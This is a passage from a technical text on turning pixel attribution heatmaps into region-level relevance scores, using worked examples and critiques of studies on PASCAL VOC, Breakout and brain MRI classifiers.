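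Density can instead overstate the importance of a tiny region. In the example with 100 pixels, two pixels with a relevance of 0.5 each would have a density of 0.5, above the 0.30 of the small box, but a share of only 10 per cent.

Negative relevance can also make the outside-inside ratio extreme, as it can with shares, when the relevance inside the box is near zero. The ratio can also hide the sign of the relevance. If the box covers half the image, +5 inside and +4 outside give a ratio of 0.8, and so do −5 and −4, although the whole image counts against the class in the second case. Reporting both densities along with the ratio makes the sign visible.

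A few extreme pixels can dominate any of these measures. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that plain gradient maps had the largest share inside the box of any attribution method for the network ResNet-50, but only because a few pixels had enormous values. For a box of $n$ pixels, the paper instead took the $n$ highest-scoring pixels and measured the fraction that lay in the box. This count is robust to extreme values, but it ignores how much relevance each pixel has, so it doesn't show how the score divides between regions.

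### Where the regions come from

The source of the regions affects whether their relevance sums add up to the image's total relevance and whether a region in one image has a counterpart in other images.

| Source | Sums add up to the total | Counterpart in other images |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding boxes and the rest | Yes, unless boxes overlap | The box of the same class |
| Segmentation masks | Yes | The same object or part |
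| Grid cells | Yes | Only if the images are aligned |
| Superpixels | Yes | Only with one partition for all images |
| Anatomical atlas | Yes, with the rest as a region | The same anatomical area |
| Segments used by XRAI | No, because they overlap | None |

#### Bounding boxes

Bounding boxes are easy to draw, but they fit many objects badly. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed at take-off, which are slim and tilted, so they need large boxes that contain mostly sky. Suppose such a plane covers 10 pixels of a 100-pixel image and its box covers 40. If a classifier relies only on the sky, and each of the 90 sky pixels has a relevance of 0.1 and the plane has none, the box has a total relevance of 3. The density of relevance is then 0.075 inside the box and 0.1 outside, and the ratio of outside to inside is 1.33. That looks like moderate use of context, even though the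 classifier relies entirely on context.

A box that cuts off part of the object instead raises the ratio, because relevance on the missing part counts as context. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained higher ratios on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and when they looked at the images, many ImageNet boxes covered much less of the object. Ratios from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

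Boxes around different objects may overlap. For example, the box around a horse may have a relevance of 6 and the box around its rider 5, with 3 in the area they share. These add up to 11, but the boxes together contain only 8. Treating the shared area as a third region restores the partition.

Boxes are also too coarse to identify an artefact. In the tagged horse photographs, the copyright tag usually counts as background, along with the grass and the fence. If the horse's box extends into the corner with the tag, the tag's relevance counts as the horse's.

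#### Segmentation masks

A segmentation mask marks the exact pixels of an object, so the sky around the aeroplane is no longer counted as part of it. But the result becomes sensitive to where the outline runs. On photographs of sheep, Lapuschkin and colleagues found much of the deep network's relevance along the animal's contour, so a mask that is slightly too tight would assign some of that relevance to the background. Gibaru and Nyiri counted the annotated boundary zone as part of the animal. They also enlarged the boxes around the heads by 10 per cent on each side, because the original boxes left out the ears.

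Good masks take work to produce. For *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) needed masks of the brain lesions caused by the disease. A program drew the initial outlines, and two experienced raters corrected them by hand. The raters knew which scans came from patients, which could have influenced their corrections.

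#### Grids, superpixels and atlases

Without annotations, an analyst can divide the image into a regular grid or into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Grid cells cut through objects, while superpixels tend to follow visible edges. Both methods assign each pixel to exactly one region. However, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that the number of superpixels depends on the image and the algorithm. A region may therefore have a high sum only because the algorithm left it in one piece, and a superpixel in one image does not correspond to the superpixel with the same number in another.

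In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) solved the second problem by averaging the edges of all test images and computing a single superpixel partition from the result. To test whether networks trained on skewed data relied on cues to a person's sex, they ranked regions by mean relevance. They then correlated this ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex, after subtracting the part explained by a network trained on balanced data.

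For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 on photographs of faces and between 0.90 and 0.92 on chest X-rays across two grids and two superpixel partitions. The choice of partition made little difference, but these face crops and frontal X-rays were unusually uniform. The method assumes that images are roughly aligned, whereas in the PASCAL VOC photographs the same grid cell might contain a horse's head in one image and a fence in another.

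An anatomical atlas gives regions a fixed meaning by assigning each point of a standard brain to a named area. Achara and colleagues used one with 95 regions. Researchers must align each scan with the standard brain before applying an atlas, and alignment errors move relevance into neighbouring areas. Böhle and colleagues warped the scans non-linearly to fit. Eitel and colleagues used only a linear alignment, which preserves individual differences in anatomy, so the atlas's borders may not match those in a particular brain. Lesions need individual masks because they appear in different places in different people, and an atlas doesn't help with such features.

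#### Regions grown from the heatmap

XRAI, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the heatmap itself to decide which regions to highlight. It works in four steps:

1. Segment the image six times, from fine to coarse, and drop segments of fewer than 20 pixels. Each segmentation covers the image, so the segments together have about six times its area.
2. Extend every segment by 5 pixels, because relevance often lies on both sides of an edge.
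3. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline. A single black baseline would give black pixels no relevance.
4. Starting with nothing selected, repeatedly add the segment with the highest gain until the selection covers the image or no segments remain.

If $C$ is the area already selected, the gain of a segment $s$ is the relevance density of its new pixels:

$$g(s) = \frac{R(s \setminus C)}{|s \setminus C|}$$

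For example, segment A has 10 pixels and a total relevance of 8. Segment B contains all of A and has 20 pixels and a relevance of 10. Segment C has 10 separate pixels and a relevance of 3. The densities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so A is selected first. B then adds only 10 new pixels with a relevance of 2, a density of 0.2, so C is selected before B. The three segment sums add up to 21, but the pixels they cover have a total relevance of only 13. To calculate each segment's share of the relevance, an analyst therefore has to count each pixel once, in the segment that added it. The paper's reported results use a variant that computes the density over the selection and the new segment together.

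XRAI is useful for finding regions that the analyst had not thought of. But it selects them for their density, so a high density in the first few regions is not a finding about the classifier. On an ImageNet dataset with segmentation masks, XRAI matched object outlines better than Grad-CAM or the integrated gradients it builds on, with an area under the curve of 0.836 against 0.742 and 0.729. Some of this gain may come from the segments, which follow the edges of objects whatever the classifier does. In a test that revealed the highest-ranked parts of a blurred image to ResNet-50 and measured how quickly its confidence returned, XRAI and Grad-CAM were almost level, at 0.749 and 0.760.

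*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) replaces integrated gradients in XRAI with other attribution methods and compares the resulting regions with segmentation masks.

### Methods that score regions directly

Many methods skip the pixel heatmap and measure how the classifier's output changes when some regions of the image are hidden. LIME is a well-known example. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes it, LIME creates many altered copies of an image, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs and uses the model's coefficients as region scores. The regions are usually superpixels.

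*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) keeps whole superpixels that contain enough high-scoring pixels, because selecting only the highest-scoring pixels can leave scattered fragments. It then looks for the highest threshold at which these superpixels alone still lead to the original prediction. The method returns these superpixels without assigning an amount of relevance to each.

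For classification, *PhaseWin* (2026) divides an image into 50 regions and searches directly for a ranking of them. To compare this with heatmap methods, the paper first aggregates each heatmap's pixel values into region scores. A ranking shows which region to inspect first, but not whether that region supplied 10 or 90 per cent of the evidence.

Fixed regions are a problem in very large images, because small ones require too many evaluations and large ones can hide a small but decisive detail. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, start with 16 large squares. They replace each square with a coarse version of itself and record the change in the score:

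$$\Delta(M) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus M})$$

Here $x_{\setminus M}$ is the image with region $M$ replaced. The method then divides each of the squares with the largest changes into four and repeats the test on the smaller squares. Finally, it hides random combinations of regions and uses a regression to rank the regions that the search left unresolved.

If at most four squares need dividing at each level, and the smallest squares have sides of 16 pixels, an image with sides of 8,192 pixels takes up to 129 evaluations for the search and 127 for the regression. Covering every 16-pixel square would take 262,145 evaluations. On microscope slides of lymph nodes with billions of pixels, the method needed a median of 176 evaluations. It ranked a random tumour patch above a random normal one with probability 0.949, the highest among the perturbation methods tested. The second-best method scored 0.922,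 and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Region relevance and the effect of removing a region

A region's relevance equals the drop in score from removing that region if the score is a sum of separate contributions that are zero for a removed region. The two numbers can differ when regions interact, so a relevance of 3 does not always mean that the score would fall by 3 without the region.

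Two toy functions show how far apart they can be. Each has two regions, represented by a single number, and removing a region sets its number to zero. The first function multiplies the numbers and the second takes the larger one:

| | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two regions | 2 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Relevance of each region | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from removing either region | 6 | 0 |
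| Loss from removing both | 6 | 6 |

For the product, the relevance comes from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. As both regions' values grow from zero, the gradient for the first region rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the region's value of 2 gives a relevance of 3. The second region has an average gradient of 1 and a value of 3, so its relevance is also 3. Removing either region reduces the output from 6 to 0.

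For the maximum, Montavon and colleagues give a small network of rectifier neurons. For non-negative inputs it computes

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

With two equal inputs, only the last term is active, and LRP splits its 6 points equally. Removing either region doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies a 6. The split depends on how the network computes the maximum. Many networks use a max-pooling neuron, which passes on its largest input. LRP usually gives that input all the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri show that in a tie the relevance can be either 6 and 0 or 0 and 6, so a tiny change in brightness can move all the relevance from one region to the other.

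When either a horse's body or a copyright tag is sufficient evidence for a classifier, its score behaves like the maximum of the two. The tag may have half the relevance, but covering only the tag leaves the score unchanged, so that test alone would wrongly suggest that the tag doesn't matter. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that redundant or interacting regions can appear unimportant in their search because it removes regions one at a time.

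Even in simple networks, a pixel's relevance can differ from the effect of setting it to zero. In the two-pixel network from the first section, pixel 2 has a relevance of −2, and setting it to zero raises the score by 2, from 2 to 4, which matches its relevance. Pixel 1 has a relevance of +4, but setting it to zero lowers the score by only 3, from 2 to −1. The drop is smaller than 4 because, without pixel 1, the sum at neuron B is −1, which the rectifier replaces with zero.

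Kapishnikov and colleagues partly overlook this distinction when they argue for XRAI. They claim that if adding the cat to an empty image raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, the cat's relevance must be positive and the dog's −0.4. But integrated gradients guarantees only the total over all pixels, here 0.6. How that total is divided between the animals depends on how the output changes along the path from the baseline to the image, where both animals appear gradually and together.

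The effect of removing a region also depends on what replaces it. In the product example, replacing the first region's value with 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, but replacing it with 1 lowers the output only to 3. Danese and colleagues replace the region with a coarse version that keeps its average colours, so their scores measure the effect of losing its finer detail.

Shapley values, which some region methods compute, average the effect of removing a region over different combinations of the others. One such method, h-Shap, divides an image into quadrants and evaluates all 16 combinations of present and absent quadrants. With two regions, a region's Shapley value is the average drop in output from removing it when the other region is present and when it is absent. For the product this is (6 + 0)/2 = 3, and for the maximum it is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. The values add up to the output, but like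 the relevance, they are the same for both functions. A single number per region cannot distinguish evidence that works only in combination from redundant evidence. Distinguishing them requires removing regions both separately and together.

### Which hidden units carry a region's evidence

Region relevance shows how much of the score comes from a dog's head, but not which parts of the network recognised it. Concept relevance propagation, a form of filtering, starts from one channel and shows where in the image the evidence for that channel lies. Gibaru and Nyiri also work in the other direction, from a region to the channels.

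For a hidden unit $v$ with relevance $R_v$, LRP determines the fraction $q_v(M)$ of that relevance that ends up in region $M$. The part of the region's evidence that passes through the unit is

$$R_v(M) = R_v \, q_v(M)$$

The small example network has two inputs, a bias, two hidden units and an output of 6. One input also connects directly to the output.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
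| Through unit 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Through unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct connection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Unit 1 has a relevance of 3, and two thirds of it reaches input 2, so 2 of that input's 3 points come through unit 1. Each row shows where a unit's evidence lies, and each column shows which units carry a region's evidence. The columns add up correctly only if every path from the region to the output appears in exactly one row, so the direct connection needs its own row. In VGG-16, every path from a pixel to the output crosses each convolutional layer once, so the rows only need to cover the channels of one layer. After the usual backward pass, one forward pass per region gives the fraction of each unit's relevance that reaches that region.

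Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to 63 cat and 137 dog photographs, which they divided into head, body and background. The head received about half of the pixel relevance but covered only 21 per cent of the median image. Under the rule that follows only positive contributions, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and its relevance per pixel was higher in 198 of the 200 photographs. Under the rule that sets its weights by each neuron's activity, it received 2.1 times as much per pixel. The background carried 18 per cent of the output and the body 22 per cent, although the background was almost twice as large as the body.

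The evidence from the head passed through relatively few channels. In the median photograph, 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer carried half of it, as did 65 channels in an earlier layer of the same width. The ten channels that carried the most evidence from the head drew 76 per cent of their evidence from it. Only three of them were also among the top ten for the body, so the network appears to recognise the two parts largely through different channels.

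These figures describe how one LRP rule distributes the score. Since VGG-16's heatmaps hardly depend on the chosen class under either rule, the high density on the head does not show that the head distinguishes a class from its closest rival. Gibaru and Nyiri also stress that they did not test the channels causally. The 24 leading channels carry half of the head's 42 per cent of the output, or about 21 per cent. But channels can interact, as regions can, so switching these off could lower the score by much more or much less than that.

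## Comparing region scores across a dataset

A region score, such as the relevance density inside the box around a horse, describes one decision about one image. To describe a class or a classifier, an analyst computes the same score for many images, summarises the results and compares the summary with one for a different classifier, a different class or group of people, or an earlier stage of training.

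### What has to match across images

Region scores are comparable across a dataset only if the region refers to the same thing in every image. In photographs, the region can be the area inside the box around the labelled object, whether that object is a horse that fills the image or one that stands far away. In a video game, the region can be the ball, which a program can find in every frame. In brain scans, locating the same area requires either a shared atlas or a separate outline for each person.

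If the regions come from a shared atlas, each heatmap must be aligned to it in the same way as its scan. Achara and colleagues aligned every test scan with their atlas and applied the same transformation to its attribution map. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* instead divides each person's LRP map into the regions that a segmentation program outlined in that person's own scan. These regions follow individual anatomy, but their sizes differ from person to person, and segmentation errors affect the scores.

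Böhle and colleagues caution that "hippocampus" in an atlas study means the area the atlas labels as hippocampus, which may not match a given patient's anatomy. They expect the match to be worse in people with Alzheimer's disease, because parts of their brains have shrunk. The error may therefore differ between the patients and the healthy people the study compares.

The heatmaps being compared must also explain the same output. Böhle and colleagues explained the score for Alzheimer's disease in everyone, including people the network classified as healthy. If they had explained the predicted class instead, the heatmaps would have shown evidence of disease for patients and evidence of health for everyone else, and the difference between the groups would have had no clear meaning.

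### Mean, median or full distribution

Suppose one corner of the image has 80 per cent of the relevance in two of ten photographs and 5 per cent in the other eight. The corner's mean share is 20 per cent, which describes none of the photographs. Its median share is 5 per cent, which describes eight of them but not the other two. Only the full distribution shows that there are two groups.

A high mean also doesn't prove that a region contributes consistently. *Spatiotemporal deep learning for early detection of isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* averages the attribution maps of all participants in a group to emphasise the regions that contribute most consistently. But a region with a relevance of 10 in one person out of ten and 0 in the others has the same mean as a region with a relevance of 1 in all ten.

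Averaging ratios is also a problem because the result depends on which region is the denominator. If two images have outside-inside ratios of 4 and 0.25, their mean is 2.125, which suggests that relevance is denser outside the box. Dividing inside by outside gives 0.25 and 4, which have the same mean but suggest that relevance is denser inside. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, and here it gives a typical ratio of 1.

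*An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer’s disease* compares the distributions of region scores in four groups: healthy people, two groups with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. It computes each test subject's mean attribution in 55 brain regions and drops every region in which fewer than 99 per cent of the subjects exceed a threshold. It then applies a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the groups by the ranks of their values. The threshold rule removes noise, but it would also remove a region that is decisive for only one patient in twenty.

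A dataset can contain fewer independent cases than images. Böhle and colleagues had 172 test scans from 60 people, who were scanned up to three times each. Two scans of the same brain usually have similar heatmaps, so an error bar calculated as if the 172 scans were independent would be too narrow.

### Context in the PASCAL VOC photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the outside-inside ratio for both classifiers on all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The table shows the ratios for nine of these classes, along with the deep network's lead in average precision.

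| Class | Ratio, Fisher vector | Ratio, deep network | Deep network's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 6.3 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | 34.9 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.9 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 | 21.4 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 24.5 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 | 5.3 |

For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was slightly denser outside the box than inside. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the high ratios for boats and aeroplanes by the water and the sky, which nearly always accompany them. The classifier also had ratios of about 0.5 or more for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants, which appear in the same indoor scenes. Its ratios for bicycles, cars and motorbikes were low, between 0.17 and 0.25. All three are common on streets, so a street is poor evidence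 for any one of them. For sheep, the classifier relied on the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box.

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context than the deep network. The average ratios over the 20 classes support this, at 0.43 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.30 for the deep network, but boats, aeroplanes and birds account for three quarters of the difference. Over the other 17 classes, the averages are 0.36 and 0.33, and the deep network has the higher ratio in 8 of the 20 classes. The figures are therefore clearer evidence of heavy context use in a few classes than of a general tendency.

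The deep network's ratios were lowest for aeroplanes, sheep, birds, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors. Its average precision was higher than the Fisher vector classifier's in all seven classes, by a mean of 20 points, compared with 7 points in the other 13. For chairs and sofas, where its ratios were highest, it had almost no lead. This is consistent with the idea that a classifier relies less on the surroundings when it recognises the object well. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only 20 classes, and cars don't fit the pattern well, with a low ratio but only a small lead.

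Comparing the two classifiers on one class is safer than comparing two classes, because both classifiers are measured against the same boxes. Objects of different classes, such as aeroplanes and sheep, fill their boxes to very different degrees. Even within a class, some of the difference between the classifiers may come from how the heatmaps were made. According to the later paper on Clever Hans predictors, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for the deep network and the ε-rule for the Fisher vector classifier. For the Fisher vector classifier, they also spread the relevance of each local descriptor evenly over the image patch it covers. When a patch straddles the edge of a box, this moves relevance across the edge, which tends to pull the ratio towards 1.

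The original paper defines the ratio for a single image and does not state how it combines the images of a class. One number per class also does not show where the relevance outside the box lies, so neither the 0.40 for horses nor the 0.09 for aeroplanes indicates an artefact.

#### Three networks on ImageNet

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement on the ImageNet validation images with three pretrained networks: CaffeNet, VGG CNN S and GoogleNet. GoogleNet, which is deeper and more accurate than CaffeNet, used much less context. They reported separate values for the 333 classes each network recognised best and the 333 it recognised worst. In the example heatmaps, GoogleNet's relevance was sparser, and in a photograph of a scooter, GoogleNet reacted least to the edge between dark trees and the sky.

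Depth is only one possible reason, because the networks also differ in their types of layers and in the size and spacing of their first filters. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not vary these properties one at a time. The tight ImageNet boxes raise the ratios of all three networks, but the comparison is still fair because the networks share the same boxes.

### Following objects through training in Breakout

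Region scores can also be compared between stages of training. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks on the Atari game Breakout for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. The networks receive the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and predict the long-term reward of each possible action. The heatmaps explain the prediction for the action with the highest value.

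To test every copy on the same images, the team recorded 2,000 frames of a game played by a fully trained network and selected 500 from its early phase and 500 from its late phase. In their own games, the early copies would rarely have dug a tunnel through the wall, so there would usually have been no tunnel to measure. The drawback is that the early copies were tested on situations they would not have reached themselves.

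The team defined three regions:

- The ball is a rectangle with two pixels of padding on each side. It counts only while the ball is below the wall, because otherwise the rectangle would include relevance that belongs to the bricks.
- The paddle is a similar rectangle, which counts only when it does not overlap with the ball's.
- The tunnel consists of all the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

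For each region they computed the relative relevance

$$r = \frac{R(M) \, / \, |M|}{\sum_p R_p \, / \, N}$$

Here $M$ is the object's region and $N$ is the number of pixels in the frame. The result is the region's share of the relevance divided by its share of the area, so a value of 1 means the region's relevance per pixel equals the frame's average. Dividing by the total relevance matters because better-trained networks predict higher rewards, which raises their relevance everywhere.

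The larger a region is, the lower its maximum relative relevance. If a ball region of 40 pixels has 10 per cent of the relevance, its relative relevance is 0.1 × 7,056/40 = 17.6. A tunnel of 200 pixels with the same 10 per cent has a relative relevance of only 3.5. The curves therefore show when an object becomes important better than they show which object supplies more of the evidence.

The ball's relative relevance rose first, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The relative relevance of the tunnel began to rise after about 40 epochs and levelled off at around 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to how soon each object affects the score. The ball's path is directly connected to winning points or losing a ball, the paddle affects only later points, and a tunnel brings a reward only after many more steps. The networks also responded to the ball before they could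 play moderately well, which suggests that they learned to recognise objects before they learned how to act on them.

The same measurement showed differences between network designs. A network with one convolutional layer fewer took about five epochs longer to focus on the ball and paddle, but its tunnel relevance eventually rose higher. A network with all the convolutional layers but one fully connected layer instead of two focused on the ball and paddle very early and never on the tunnel. It returned the ball only three times out of four.

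The team also varied the size of the replay memory, which stores past game situations for use as training examples. With 50,000 situations, the shift towards the tunnel started earlier, was more gradual and ended at a lower level. With five million, it came later and more abruptly, probably because poorly played early games stayed in the memory for longer. When a strategy appears therefore depends partly on the training settings.

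#### Why plain gradients missed the tunnel

Sensitivity analysis gave no response on the tunnel. A network can predict a high reward because a tunnel is open, but slightly brightening one pixel in the tunnel barely changes the prediction, so the gradient there is close to zero.

LRP assigned relevance to the tunnel only because the team chose a suitable rule. The cleared pixels are black, with a value of zero, so the basic rule would have given them no relevance either. For the lowest layer, the team therefore used a rule that distributes relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Anyone who repeated the analysis with the basic rule throughout could wrongly conclude that the networks do not use the tunnel.

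To follow a single game, the team added up the relevance in each row of pixels and lined up the results for successive frames. The ball appears as a zigzag line in the resulting picture. Between epochs 2 and 200, the relevance became concentrated in a narrower part of the frame.

### Brain regions

In brain scans, researchers compare regions with each other, and they compare the same region in different people. These two comparisons need different corrections for size.

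#### Density, gain and sum

Böhle and colleagues compared regions within the brain, so they had to prevent large areas from dominating. Besides density, they used gain, which is a region's relevance divided by its average in healthy people. Gain is meant to discount regions that carry a little evidence of disease in everyone. It was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease is known to affect.

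Gain was also the least stable of their scores. When the team changed how strongly the LRP rule counts negative contributions, the ten highest-scoring regions stayed fairly similar for sum and density but changed considerably for gain. Stronger weighting makes the heatmaps sparser, so a region's average relevance in healthy people can fall almost to zero. A region with a relevance of 0.02 in patients and 0.001 in healthy people has a gain of 20, five times that of a region with 2 and 0.5.

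The densities varied much more among patients than among healthy people. To illustrate this, the team picked the two patients with the most different regional profiles from those the network classified with a score above 90 per cent. In one, the evidence came mainly from the temporal lobe, and in the other mainly from frontal areas. The team suggests that the network may have learned to recognise subtypes of the disease. However, because these two patients were chosen for being extreme, they show how wide the range is but not whether the other patients fall into groups.

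Among correctly classified patients, LRP relevance in the hippocampus was higher when the hippocampus was smaller, with a correlation of −0.56. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not significant. This is some evidence that LRP relevance reflected actual shrinkage, although the correlation weakened to −0.36 when negative contributions were weighted most strongly.

Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, compared the same region across 1,855 people, using sums instead of densities. Their networks estimate a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 4.3 years for the type of scan used in most of the analysis. They fixed the constant in the output layer at the sample's average age, so positive relevance is evidence that a person is older than average, and negative relevance is evidence that they are younger.

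Hofmann and colleagues used sums because relevance is conserved. If two people receive the same age estimate, the same total relevance is spread over more voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) in the larger brain, so its density is lower even though the network has the same amount of evidence. This matters when working with each person's own anatomy, as they did. Böhle and colleagues had less need to worry about it because they warped all brains to one template, which gives a region the same number of voxels in everyone.

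Each region's relevance was correlated with measurements of its tissue. In 42 of 68 regions of the cortex, thinner tissue went with more relevance for old age (average correlation −0.20). The strongest correlations were with volume: −0.52 for the grey matter in the left half of the cerebellum and 0.69 for the right lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity that grows with age.

These correlations may overstate how much the networks rely on each region. If a region always supplies 1 per cent of the evidence, its relevance is +0.2 years in a person whose estimate is 20 years above average and −0.2 years in one whose estimate is 20 years below. Since the cortex thins with age, relevance and thickness will correlate even if the network ignores thickness in that region. Size may also affect the correlation for the ventricles, because relevance is summed over more voxels and a longer boundary when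 the cavity is larger. In the cerebellum, this size effect would work in the opposite direction to the observed negative correlation, which makes that correlation harder to dismiss.

Even within this study, the choice between sum and mean depended on the question. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the networks use perivascular spaces, tiny fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, by comparing the mean relevance in these spaces with that of the whole brain in the same person. On one type of scan, it was higher than the average over all voxels, but not higher than the average over voxels with positive relevance. They concluded that the networks did not consistently use these channels.

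#### How stable a ranking is

Many studies list the most important regions, so it matters how easily that list changes. *Imaging-genetics-based dementia risk prediction using deep survival neural networks* ranks regions by mean Grad-CAM value, with the amygdala, nucleus accumbens, putamen, hippocampus and subcallosal area at the top. The network was trained in five rounds of cross-validation, each using a different part of the data, and the ranking from one round broadly agreed with the average of all five. This comparison helps check whether the ranking depends on a particular training run, but it does not test the choice of attribution method or regional score.

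In *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish 101 patients, whose scans looked normal to radiologists, from 101 healthy people, with an average accuracy of 76 per cent. They combined the patients' heatmaps into one map by multiplying each voxel's summed relevance by the number of patients for whom its relevance was positive. They then scaled the map to run from 0 to 1 and scored each of 111 regions by the fraction of its voxels above a threshold.

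Raising the threshold from 0.545 to 0.550 lowered the average region score from 0.78 to 0.15. The regions' order almost reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.855 between the two thresholds, and the two top 20s had no regions in common. Above 0.555, neighbouring thresholds gave very similar rankings.

A likely cause is the scaling. The formula for the combined map adds relevance of both signs, so scaling the map to between 0 and 1 moves zero relevance to somewhere in the middle. About 64 per cent of the voxels in the average region lay between 0.545 and 0.550, as expected if zero had moved there. With a threshold just below that point, clearly negative voxels lower a region's score, while with one just above it, clearly positive voxels raise the score. Regions with strong relevance of both signs would then rank last at the lower threshold and first at the higher one.

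Wang and colleagues based their main results on a threshold of 0.55, at the edge of this jump. Nine of their ten highest regions were in the temporal lobe and its inner structures, which fits the disease. The stability at higher thresholds lends this result some support, but the final list alone doesn't show that a slightly different threshold would have produced a nearly opposite one. Thresholding also makes the order of steps matter. With plain means, averaging across heatmaps and then across a region's voxels gives the same result as the reverse order, provided the region is the same in everyone.

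#### Comparing heatmaps on binarised scans

When all scans are aligned, researchers can compare whole heatmaps without dividing them into regions. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues did this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) to find out whether networks use the texture of brain tissue or only its shape. They used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex.

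They trained the same network design on eight versions of the scans. Four showed the whole head, and four showed only the brain after skull-stripping, a common step that removes everything else. In each set, one version kept the shades of grey and three were binarised, meaning every voxel became black or white depending on a brightness threshold. They compared all heatmaps with those from the skull-stripped grey scans.

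| Version | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped | Heatmap correlation, whole head | Heatmap correlation, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | Reference |
| Low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| High threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Removing the shades of grey from the skull-stripped scans barely reduced accuracy. The low threshold keeps little more than the brain's outline, yet accuracy was still 78.1 per cent, and the heatmaps at this threshold correlated best with the reference. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and on the contour that skull-stripping creates, and they call this a Clever Hans effect.

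The accuracies are strong evidence that texture is unnecessary, but the heatmaps are weaker evidence that the networks use the same features. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The table of similarities also doesn't compare two networks trained separately on the same version, which would show how much heatmaps differ by chance. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, which alone makes the skull-stripped heatmaps more alike because they all have to concentrate on the same area.

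The choice of similarity measure matters too. The low-threshold scans of the whole head and the medium-threshold skull-stripped scans had similar scores on a structural similarity index, 0.87 and 0.86, but their correlation scores were 0.08 and 0.56.

The contour also may not be an artefact in the same sense as a copyright tag, because brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease and their outline contains real information about it. Without skull-stripping, whole-head scans with the high threshold gave better results than grey ones, apparently because the threshold made the ventricles and the hippocampus stand out. The results fit a broader explanation, also given by Tinauer and colleagues, that the networks follow strong contrasts from either anatomy or preprocessing.

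### Parts of the face in video

In video, relevance can also be summed over time. In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate depression severity from clips of people's faces, using 300 recordings of 150 participants. They explained its estimates with DeepLift, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a neutral input.

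Each clip has 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, so its attribution map contains 602,112 numbers. Summing over the colour channels leaves 200,704 numbers, one per pixel, which form a heatmap for each frame. Summing over the pixels in each frame leaves 16 numbers, which show when in the clip the evidence appeared. The team compared these 16 numbers with facial movements detected by separate software. Nose wrinkling correlated with evidence of severe depression, and the movements of a genuine smile correlated with evidence against it.

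To compare participants, Moreno and colleagues summed relevance around the mouth, nose, jaw, eyes and eyebrows. Among participants with moderate or severe depression, the mouth had high relevance when the network was right and low relevance when it underestimated the severity. Among those with little or no depression, the nose had low relevance when the network was right and high relevance when it overestimated the severity. They suggest that the errors in the first group may have occurred because some participants were talkative, and those in the second because some wrinkled their noses.

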